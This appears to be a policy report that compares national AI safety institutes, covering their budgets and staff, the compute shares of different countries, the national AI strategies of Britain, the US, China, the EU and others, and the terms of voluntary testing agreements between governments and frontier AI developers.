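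A country's share of AI computing power can be very different when measured by ownership rather than location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but some of their chips are outside the United States. When Microsoft runs a data center in Britain, the British government can tax and inspect it, but Microsoft, which is bound by American law, decides who uses the chips. Location is the better basis for measuring economic activity, but ownership probably matters more for judging who can train a frontier model.

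Epoch AI also maintains a database of chip imports, described in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that uses customs and production data to estimate where the chips are. This is a much better way to compare computing power than counting data centers. Britain has more data centers than China in the table above, but that doesn't mean it has more computing power. Stanford HAI warns that these counts ignore the size of the facilities and how heavily companies use them.

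These shares go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so most of the chips in use are less than two years old. One large construction program can change a small country's share within a year or two.

### Budgets and staff of the safety institutes

Reliable figures are much harder to find for safety institutes than for industry. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the European think tank CFG, offers the most convenient comparison, but its figures date from 2024. The table combines these figures with newer official budgets for Britain and the United States. The starting dates are approximate because CFG mostly gives the date when an institute's leaders took up their posts.

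| Body | Start | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | November 2023, from a taskforce of April 2023 | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30, before new money announced in October 2026 |
| US CAISI | Announced November 2023, leader in February 2024 | $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canada's institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
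| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | June 2022 | S$50 million to set it up |
| Japan's institute | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 |
| France's evaluation center | July 2024 | Unclear in 2024 |

CFG left South Korea and Australia out of its detailed comparison because they had announced too little about their plans. It also does not cover India or China in detail. These four countries include the world's second-largest AI industry and its third-largest producer of notable models, so this gap seriously weakens any claim about how large industries affect safety work.

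The British figures are the firmest. Britain's science department planned to spend £240 million on AISI over the four years to 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. Spread evenly over the same four years, the extra money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £90 million.

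Older tables can badly understate an institute's funding. CFG's table lists "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030" for Britain, which a reader could easily take for the institute's entire budget for the decade. CFG explains in the text that the £100 million was an initial investment and that the government had also promised to maintain yearly funding.

Sources disagree on CAISI's current budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million, while IFP, a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million. Congress had set aside $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. *NIST Budget Update* also shows the White House asking Congress for $28 million for fiscal 2027. All the current figures are a fraction of AISI's budget, and even $28 million would be only about a third of what Britain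 had already planned for 2026/27.

For every million dollars of private AI investment in 2025, Britain budgeted about $15,000 for its institute and the United States about $38. The ratio is crude, because testing a model costs the same whether its developer raised $1 billion or $40 billion, but it shows that institute budgets have not grown in proportion to the industry.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but comparable numbers for the other institutes are scarce. CFG compared how quickly the institutes hired. Within 81 days, Britain's institute had recruited people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. The American institute had a head of AI safety after 74 days, while the EU AI Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist after more than 104 days. The comparison is two years old and is weak evidence about the EU AI Office today,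 but it suggests that Britain got more from its early spending than budget figures show.

Budgets also don't measure how well an institute is functioning. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the American center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. More money alone would not fix either problem.

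### What an institute's budget includes

AISI may spend some of its money on other people's research. It says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants but does not make clear how much of that comes from its own annual budget. If £15 million came out of a single year's £66 million, AISI would still have £51 million for its own staff and tests, more than four times CAISI's entire budget.

AISI's budget also leaves out its priority access to public supercomputers that cost more than £1.5 billion. An institute with the same budget but no such access would have to rent computing power or run fewer tests. The two corrections have opposite effects, and nobody has published enough detail to say which is larger.

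The EU AI Office is hard to compare for a different reason. Its €46.5 million had to cover codes of practice and enforcement of the AI Act as well as testing, so the fairest American comparison might be a larger part of NIST than CAISI alone. Singapore's center also does work on trust and content labeling that has little to do with frontier models.

A country without frontier developers can buy a lot of safety capacity, but much of the capacity of Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab would come from those developers. The lab, which will be separate from AISI, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits could make the lab far more capable than its public funding alone would, but they would also leave it dependent on two of the companies whose products the British government tests.

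### A worked rank correlation

Comparing how jurisdictions rank on domestic industry size and on safety capacity is one way to test whether the two go together. Only five jurisdictions in the table have usable budget figures, so the example below is illustrative. It measures industry by private investment in 2025 and safety capacity by published budgets, using one year's funding for Britain, the United States and Canada and the full setup grant for the EU and Singapore.

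Stanford HAI gives no investment total for the EU, but France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden together attracted $10.4 billion, more than Britain did. Britain's £66 million budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The EU's grant is worth about $54 million, and Singapore's was worth $37 million. Canada's C$10 million a year is roughly $7 million.

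| Jurisdiction | Rank by investment | Rank by institute budget | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| European Union | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Canada | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. With n jurisdictions and no ties, the formula is:

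ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10

In these figures, the size of a jurisdiction's AI industry is almost uncorrelated with its institute's budget. The United States fits a positive correlation least well, with the largest industry but the second-smallest budget. Britain and Singapore deviate in the other direction, with budgets that rank higher than their industries. Even if counting Google DeepMind as British moved Britain above the EU in the investment ranking, ρ would rise only to 0.20.

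The result depends much more on how the setup grants are spread over time. If the EU and Singapore spent theirs over five years, as Canada planned to do, the EU would have about $10.8 million a year, just behind the American CAISI's $11 million, and Singapore would have about $7.4 million. CAISI would move up to second place and ρ would rise to 0.60, or to 0.70 if Canada also moved just ahead of Singapore. Neither government has publicly settled the spending period, so any value of ρ rests on an assumption about it.

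A correlation of 0.60 would not be strong evidence of a link either. Five jurisdictions can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 21 of those give a correlation of 0.60 or higher. If institute budgets had nothing to do with industry, a correlation that high would still occur by chance more than one time in six.

Adding Japan, South Korea and Australia would bring the sample to eight, but would not help much without their budgets. Even if all three spend less than Britain and the original five stay in the order shown in the table, ρ could be as low as −0.40 or as high as 0.71.

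A larger sample would still leave the question of cause open. Rich countries can afford both AI companies and institutes, so the two could occur together without either causing the other. A single political decision can also move a country from one end of the ranking to the other. CFG attributes the British institute's early speed partly to strong support from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Under a different prime minister, Britain might have had the same AI industry and a much smaller institute. To separate the effects of industry, wealth and political decisions, researchers would need many more countries, or at least data on the same countries over a long period in which their industries grew and shrank.

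The American case still shows that a huge AI industry does not guarantee a well-funded institute, and the British case that a country can fund one generously even if its industry is small by American standards. Both facts are consistent with the theory that influence comes from authority over domestic developers. If that theory is right, CAISI could matter a great deal with $11 million a year because the US government can give developers orders.

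### What AI indices measure

Stanford HAI's AI Index has chapters on research, the economy and policy, and a companion called the Global Vibrancy Tool for comparing countries. Its country comparisons mostly measure the AI sector's inputs and outputs, such as money, models, papers, patents and data centers. These measures help show whether a country could build a frontier model, but none would rise if the country's safety institute persuaded a foreign developer to delay a dangerous release.

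Comparisons of AI governance have a similar limitation. CFG compares the institutes' funding, tasks, parent departments and legal roles, while Schwab and colleagues' survey of middle powers, discussed above, classifies laws and draft laws. Both describe what governments have set up. CFG also says that differences in funding may affect the institutes' relative influence. This is a reasonable guess, but CFG has no separate measure of influence to check it against.

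An index of influence over developers would need their internal records, which they rarely publish. Influence on other governments may be easier to measure. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so an index could count the institutes that have adopted it. The count would overstate AISI's influence if those institutes would otherwise have built something just as good.

The only evidence of influence in these comparisons is anecdotal. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with Britain's institute because it did the best work, not because it was there first. This supports the view that expertise helps an institute gain access, and suggests that Britain's spending produced something developers wanted. But the developers are unnamed, and companies have good reason to speak well of a government body that tests their products.

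## What national strategies say about safety and industry

When Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he argued that a country known for safe AI would attract more of the industry's jobs and investment. Most governments that later founded institutes have made a similar argument. But they want different kinds of AI industry, and few have said what they would give up if safety work drove developers away. Their strategies and speeches are good evidence of what they want, but ministers write them partly to advertise, so they are poor evidence of what governments have achieved.

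### Britain's first arguments for an institute

In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that the AI frontier was "not as far as we might assume". He said models then in development could help with climate change, crop yields and disease, and raise productivity in business and government.

The British government's founding paper for the institute concentrated on the dangers. It assigned the institute to test advanced models, research safety and share information, but not to regulate. Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. This also suited his industrial aim, since a developer could open an office in London and deal with a testing body that had no power to fine it.

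Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but its first AI strategy was mainly about growth. The investor Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, and the government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and the plan called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, AI Growth Zones for data centers, and a state unit to support British companies at the frontier of AI.

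Clifford also recommended that the safety institute keep growing and that the government invest in AI assurance, meaning tools and services for checking AI systems. He argued for assurance largely on commercial grounds, saying that people and businesses are more willing to adopt AI they trust. At the same time, he wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth.

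This approach seems unlikely to build an independent British industry. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, asks whether the government's £2 billion of AI investment amounts to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It argues that public services usually buy from established technology companies, which leaves British AI firms without the large customers they need to grow. Competition policy could help, but ai@cam thinks governments neglect it when they see regulation as a threat to foreign investment.

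The UK government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for domestic firms in April 2026. The business magazine Raconteur gives Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company in London, as an example of the firms the fund supports. Google's parent company founded Isomorphic Labs, so the fund may partly benefit an American owner.

### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name in Munich in February 2025. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle called the change a "logical next step" that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy.

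Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the risks of military AI. Frontier models have security weaknesses, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data used in training. But Khlaaf warned against superficial checks that would clear such systems for defence use before they were ready, and wanted independent evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the decision to drop bias from the renamed institute's remit.

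Renaming AISI probably changed little about its tests of frontier models, which already focused on weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards. Khlaaf's warning about partnerships has become more relevant because the British government now asks the same few companies for early access to models, investment and help running public services.

### Kendall's offer and AISI's new department

Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) describes a plan by Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary by April 2026, to cooperate with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She said that many governments had become interested in AISI after its tests showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. In July, when the institutes next met, Britain would publish its best practice on evaluating models.

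Kendall added that this should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. Britain was offering other middle powers its methods, and it gave up little by sharing them. Chatham House's plan for joint bargaining would also have required Britain to risk its own access.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. His government closed Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and divided its functions among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI had not updated its website by November 30, when it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

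The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the breakup of DSIT a mistake, arguing that three departments with wider responsibilities would find it harder to coordinate technology policy. But the move may help AISI, because its staff are now closer to the prime minister. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a cabinet-level post for the first time, according to *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump.

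AISI now works alongside government bodies that have economic aims. Burnham set up an AI Taskforce at the center of government to pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", and the Cabinet Office now has to persuade civil servants to use AI as well as oversee the institute that tests it. Jade Leung did both kinds of work at once, as the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. When Leung gave up both full-time posts in September, Narayan thanked Leung for building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, in a tribute included in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

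### Burnham's "honest broker"

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Burnham urged countries to "embrace the incredible potential of technology" (official transcript, *PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). He also offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, 2026). Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue them. He argued that Britain was well placed for this because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil.

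Tran gives the role of broker between America and China to countries on working terms with both, so being America's closest ally is a strange qualification for it. Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, reported that Burnham was promoting an American partnership during the same visit. The American government had not asked for a broker. A few hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

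Burnham did not join a global rules initiative led by Norway and Finland, although more than 20 countries supported it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told reporters that AISI's special access to American models was part of the reason Britain wanted to stay in step with the United States. Jones still thought Britain could sign and then help broker an agreement with the US government. If Jones is right about the reason, the access Britain obtained for safety testing made its government more cautious about safety diplomacy.

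By November, Burnham had a more detailed plan. A government statement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 with four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
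- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its evaluations to companies. He created a cabinet committee, which he would chair, to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. The third guardrail would matter most to AISI because it would make the kind of testing the institute does a normal expectation rather than a favor, even if the compact were voluntary.

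### What became of the British AI bill

Labour had promised binding rules, and in the King's Speech of July 2024 its new government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. It has not introduced a bill. In June 2026, when members of the House of Lords raised American restrictions on foreign access to AI, a minister favored continuing to work through international forums and with individual partners, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

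Ministers sounded more willing to legislate in the autumn. According to Hits Radio, British officials told developers that they expected full visibility over new models, and threatened a transparency law. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but emphasized expertise more. Narayan argued that laws need capable institutions behind them, citing Britain's early child labor laws, which achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The speech presented AISI as the modern example of such an institution.

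The comparison with factory inspectors also supports the opposite case, because they could enforce a law, whereas AISI depends on companies agreeing to let it in. A government that wanted a modern equivalent would need legislation as well as inspectors.

In October, the British government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But by December, ministers were putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

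The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest explanation in a BBC interview on December 6. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He feared that Britain might pass such a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", and said that having rules and no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds also rejected the idea that a government could simply "pass a law and these risks will go away".

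Reynolds was describing a real danger. Officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. But Britain's restraint has not protected that access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that in September, when Britain had no such law, the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials, and that it restored access in October. Reynolds also overlooks Britain's value as a market. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain, which is the Brussels effect argument on a smaller scale.

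The government's public position is therefore hard to follow. It has threatened developers with a law, proposed powers over them in a cyber bill, and then warned that a law might make them leave. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had pointed out in October that ministers claimed global leadership without agreeing how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. Developers may reasonably doubt the threat of a law, because a senior minister has argued on television that carrying it out would be a mistake.

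### The United States: from safety to standards

The first American institute also connected safety with industry. In its 2024 strategy, published under President Biden, the institute said that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, argued that safety would build trust, and that trust would speed up adoption and innovation.

The Trump administration rejected much of this argument. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

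The center still kept many of its tasks, including testing for what the department called demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Unlike the British institute, the American center also works against foreign regulation, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, described AI as a race for global dominance. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. It kept testing as part of national security and competition with China, assigning the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and check whether Chinese models agreed with Communist Party positions.

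The center's latest name puts innovation ahead of standards. The administration switched to the term "Super Intelligence" without becoming more worried about AI. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", and a week later he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading developers.

### China: domestic safety bodies and a world organization

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the words that distinguish the British institute's two names, so a Chinese institute would not need to choose between them. In February 2025, at an event around the Paris summit, Chinese researchers introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

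The association was set up mainly to represent China in international discussions. Unlike AISI, it did not begin as one large government testing team. Some of its members build models themselves, which gives it plenty of technical knowledge but makes it less independent. Legal power rests with other bodies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment.

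In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aimed to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and to raise adoption of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027. The government presents safety both as a condition of orderly development and as a reason for the state to keep control of what AI systems tell people.

At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. Li warned that AI could become "an exclusive game for a few countries and companies", and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. He took China's case for new global AI institutions to the United Nations that September, in a speech covered by Mace Magazine's *Li Qiang at the U.N.*

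The organization would serve China's industry as well as its diplomacy. Governments that train their officials on Chinese models and adopt technical standards written in Shanghai are more likely to buy Chinese products later. American strategy has much the same commercial aim, but the US government offers American technology through export deals instead of a world organization.

### The European Union and France

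The European Union presents itself as a regulator. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while helping companies sell trustworthy AI across a single market. The *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 added an industrial program that includes up to five "gigafactories", which are data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. The European Commission hopes that clear rules will make customers trust European AI and that public money will help European companies build it.

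The investor body PRI expects the EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents to become models for other countries. In its account of a conference on AI, these were the main policies that participants mentioned. This shows that the Act is well known, but judging by the laws compared earlier, governments seem to borrow from it selectively.

France wants to convene governments and test models, and in Mistral it has a stronger claim to a domestic champion than most middle powers do. In January 2025, it created a national institute for evaluating AI and its security by linking existing public laboratories. The government put its defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate in charge. The next month, President Macron hosted the Paris summit and announced 109 billion euros of planned AI investment, much of it from foreign companies. France is courting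 foreign data centers while promoting a national developer.

### Canada and the October 2026 partnership

Canada presents itself mainly as a research country. In 2024, its government committed C$2 billion to domestic computing power for AI. Evan Solomon, who became its first AI minister in 2025, initially said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

By September 2026, Canada was giving safety more attention. Solomon gathered ministers from like-minded countries to discuss it, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Both steps appear in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which announced a new agreement between the two countries on October 13. It extends a partnership from May 2024 and covers three subjects:

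- The two governments will work on AI security standards that each can recognize.
- They will share more information, and will use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports.
- Their institutes will regularly exchange findings on frontier models and methods for testing them.

Canada and Britain also agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but did not commit to carrying them out. The announcement describes Canada's contribution as research and Britain's as testing. It includes no promise that Canadian staff will see the unreleased models that American developers show to AISI. The partnership fits Kendall's April offer, giving a close ally methods and warnings but nothing that would require a developer's consent.

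### Japan and South Korea

Japan presents itself as a convener and adviser on AI safety. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its safety institute publishes guides that help companies evaluate and red-team their systems. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that carries no fines, and its government wants the country to become the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. The government expects much of the benefit to come from robotics, manufacturing and other fields where Japanese companies are already strong.

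South Korea wants to regulate AI and also become one of the top three AI powers. Its 2025 AI law combines support for the industry with duties meant to create trust, and the government promised to wait at least a year before fining companies. It also chose five teams, including LG's and Naver's, to compete to build national models that aim to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. When South Korea's safety institute opened in November 2024, its director described it as a partner that would help Korean companies compete and said it would not regulate them.

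### Singapore, India and Australia

Singapore presents itself as a tester of AI systems and a meeting place for researchers. It publishes free testing software called AI Verify, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testing firms. That year it also hosted researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities for AI safety. Its 2023 strategy aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. It mainly wants to attract skilled workers, regional offices and testing services, which is realistic for a small country.

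India speaks for countries that fear being excluded from frontier AI. A speech posted by the Embassy of India in Kathmandu calls cyberspace a global public good and asks for "broad and inclusive" access to frontier AI for cybersecurity, because one country's weakness endangers the rest. At home, India set aside more than 100 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, including money for subsidized computing power and Indian-language models. In 2025 it added a safety institute organized as a network of universities and other partners. Government guidelines that November told officials to prefer responsible innovation to cautionary restraint when other things are equal.

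Australia is mainly an adopter of AI and has recently joined calls for international rules. In 2024, its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The *National AI Plan* of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and a new safety institute, and sought investment in data centers. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese joined more than 20 leaders in asking for greater oversight of AI, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). He told the United Nations that countries could not leave the UN's mission to the great powers alone, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026).

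### Four kinds of strategy

The table groups these governments by the safety role they emphasize. Most claim several roles, so some of the choices are debatable.

| Strategy | Government | Safety role it claims | AI industry it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as part of state power | United States | Tester for national security, defender of its companies abroad | Global dominance, from chips to applications |
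| | China | Regulator at home, convener abroad | World leadership and AI throughout the economy |
| Rules first | European Union | Regulator | Trusted European products and large computing centers |
| Expertise as diplomacy | Britain | Tester and broker | Homegrown companies and foreign investment |
| | Singapore | Tester and meeting place | Skilled workers, regional offices and testing services |
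| | France | Convener and tester | A national developer and foreign data centers |
| Safety as support for adoption | Japan | Convener and adviser | AI in robots and manufacturing |
| | South Korea | Regulator with a supportive institute | A place among the top three AI powers |
| | Canada | Researcher and ally | Research, domestic computing power and AI companies |
| | India | Advocate for wider access | Low-cost computing and Indian-language models |
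| | Australia | Adopter and coalition member | Data centers and wider use of AI |

Industry size does not determine these choices, and a government can apparently have industrial reasons to avoid regulation with or without a frontier industry. Britain and France have comparable private AI investment, but only France has a national developer to protect. In November 2023, the month it signed the Bletchley declaration, the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, partly because they feared that strict rules would hold back European developers. Britain is reluctant to legislate for a different reason, since Reynolds worries about losing foreign models rather than burdening British ones.

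The European Commission has faced the same problem with its AI Act. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, because technical standards were not ready and it wanted to reduce costs for business. The proposal left the main duties for frontier models in place, but it weakened the claim that strict rules are an advantage for European companies, because the Commission was offering them relief from those rules.

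In China, safety and industry goals conflict over open models. The government promotes them as a way to share AI with poorer countries, and free downloads help Chinese developers win users abroad. But in a safety framework published in September 2025, the government's technical advisers warned that open models could spread flaws to other products and help criminals build malicious systems. Narayan argued similarly in London that no country could isolate itself from capable models that developers distribute openly.

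The US government wants allies to build on American technology, but during 2026 it also blocked foreign access to some American models on security grounds. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a June 2026 workshop, describes how foreign governments reacted when officials blocked access to Anthropic's Fable. The incident drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but the main response abroad was alarm that the United States could switch off a model other countries relied on, and so the security controls strengthened the case for buying less American AI.

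The same memo finds that middle powers and emerging economies rarely put catastrophic risks at the center of their plans for AI sovereignty. They worry more about dependence on foreign companies, market concentration and jobs. The workshop's participants thought serious cross-border harm might change this. Three months later, more than 20 leaders asked for greater oversight of AI in a joint statement. They included the leaders of Canada and Australia, which had moved away from regulation in 2025. Their governments had not abandoned their industrial plans, and the statement commits them to much less than a law would.

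## What testing agreements and laws give governments

British ministers have hesitated to regulate frontier AI partly because they want to keep AISI's early access to American models. The published agreements behind that access guarantee little. American agreements are more specific about testing, and EU law lets officials demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. But the US government can use export-control law to stop an American company from showing a model to foreigners, even if the company has promised them access.

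### Britain's memoranda with three developers

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on February 13, 2025. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research and support for start-ups. One sentence covers AISI. Anthropic will "continue" its research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The memorandum names no models and does not commit Anthropic to giving AISI access to any model before release.

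DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is more tentative. Cooperation "may include" joint safety research and a new program for sharing technical information with AISI. OpenAI might also take part in the government's AI Growth Zones.

Google DeepMind promised more in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis signed, the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and share signs that AI progress is speeding up, along with information on economic effects. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean a month with an unreleased model or only a better connection to one already on sale. Although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the British government had to make the agreement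 with the company's American parent, Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The one with Google DeepMind lapses after 36 months, and the others have no end date. None requires a party to give notice before leaving, so either side can stop cooperating at any time. The memoranda also have no rules on publishing test results, so they do not settle who decides whether AISI can publish a result that embarrasses a developer.

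More detailed terms probably exist elsewhere. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI refer to the companies' existing partnerships with the AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI mentions a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Someone must have settled how long testers keep a model and which safeguards the developer switches off. But if those terms exist only in private documents or emails, Parliament cannot easily check what Britain has secured or what it agreed to in return.

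### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024, the American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covering major new models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments, which would let weapons experts compare a model's answers with secret information. AISI also asks developers for versions without safeguards,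 but its published memoranda do not entitle it to them.

NIST's announcement contains no rules on publication or withdrawal. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that learns of a flaw may leave it unfixed.

| Parties | Date | Models and stage | Publication | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic | Signed February 13, 2025 | None specified | No terms | No terms, not binding |
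| Britain and OpenAI | Published July 21, 2025 | None specified | No terms | No terms, not binding |
| Britain and Google DeepMind | Published December 11, 2025 | "Frontier models", stage not specified | No terms | Lapses after 36 months, not binding |
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Major new models, before and after release | Not announced | Not announced |
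| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 5, 2026 | Frontier models, before and after release | Not announced | Not announced |

### Agreements with other governments

Anthropic has also signed with Japan and Australia. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a notice from Japan's safety institute, describes a memorandum of October 29, 2025, on exchanging information about how companies can evaluate a model's abilities, limits and risks. This would help Japanese testers design better tests, but it doesn't give them the right to run those tests on an unreleased model. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic on April 1, 2026, which states a "shared understanding and intent" to pursue the goals of Australia's National AI Plan. Anthropic still chooses which of its four partner governments to show a new model.

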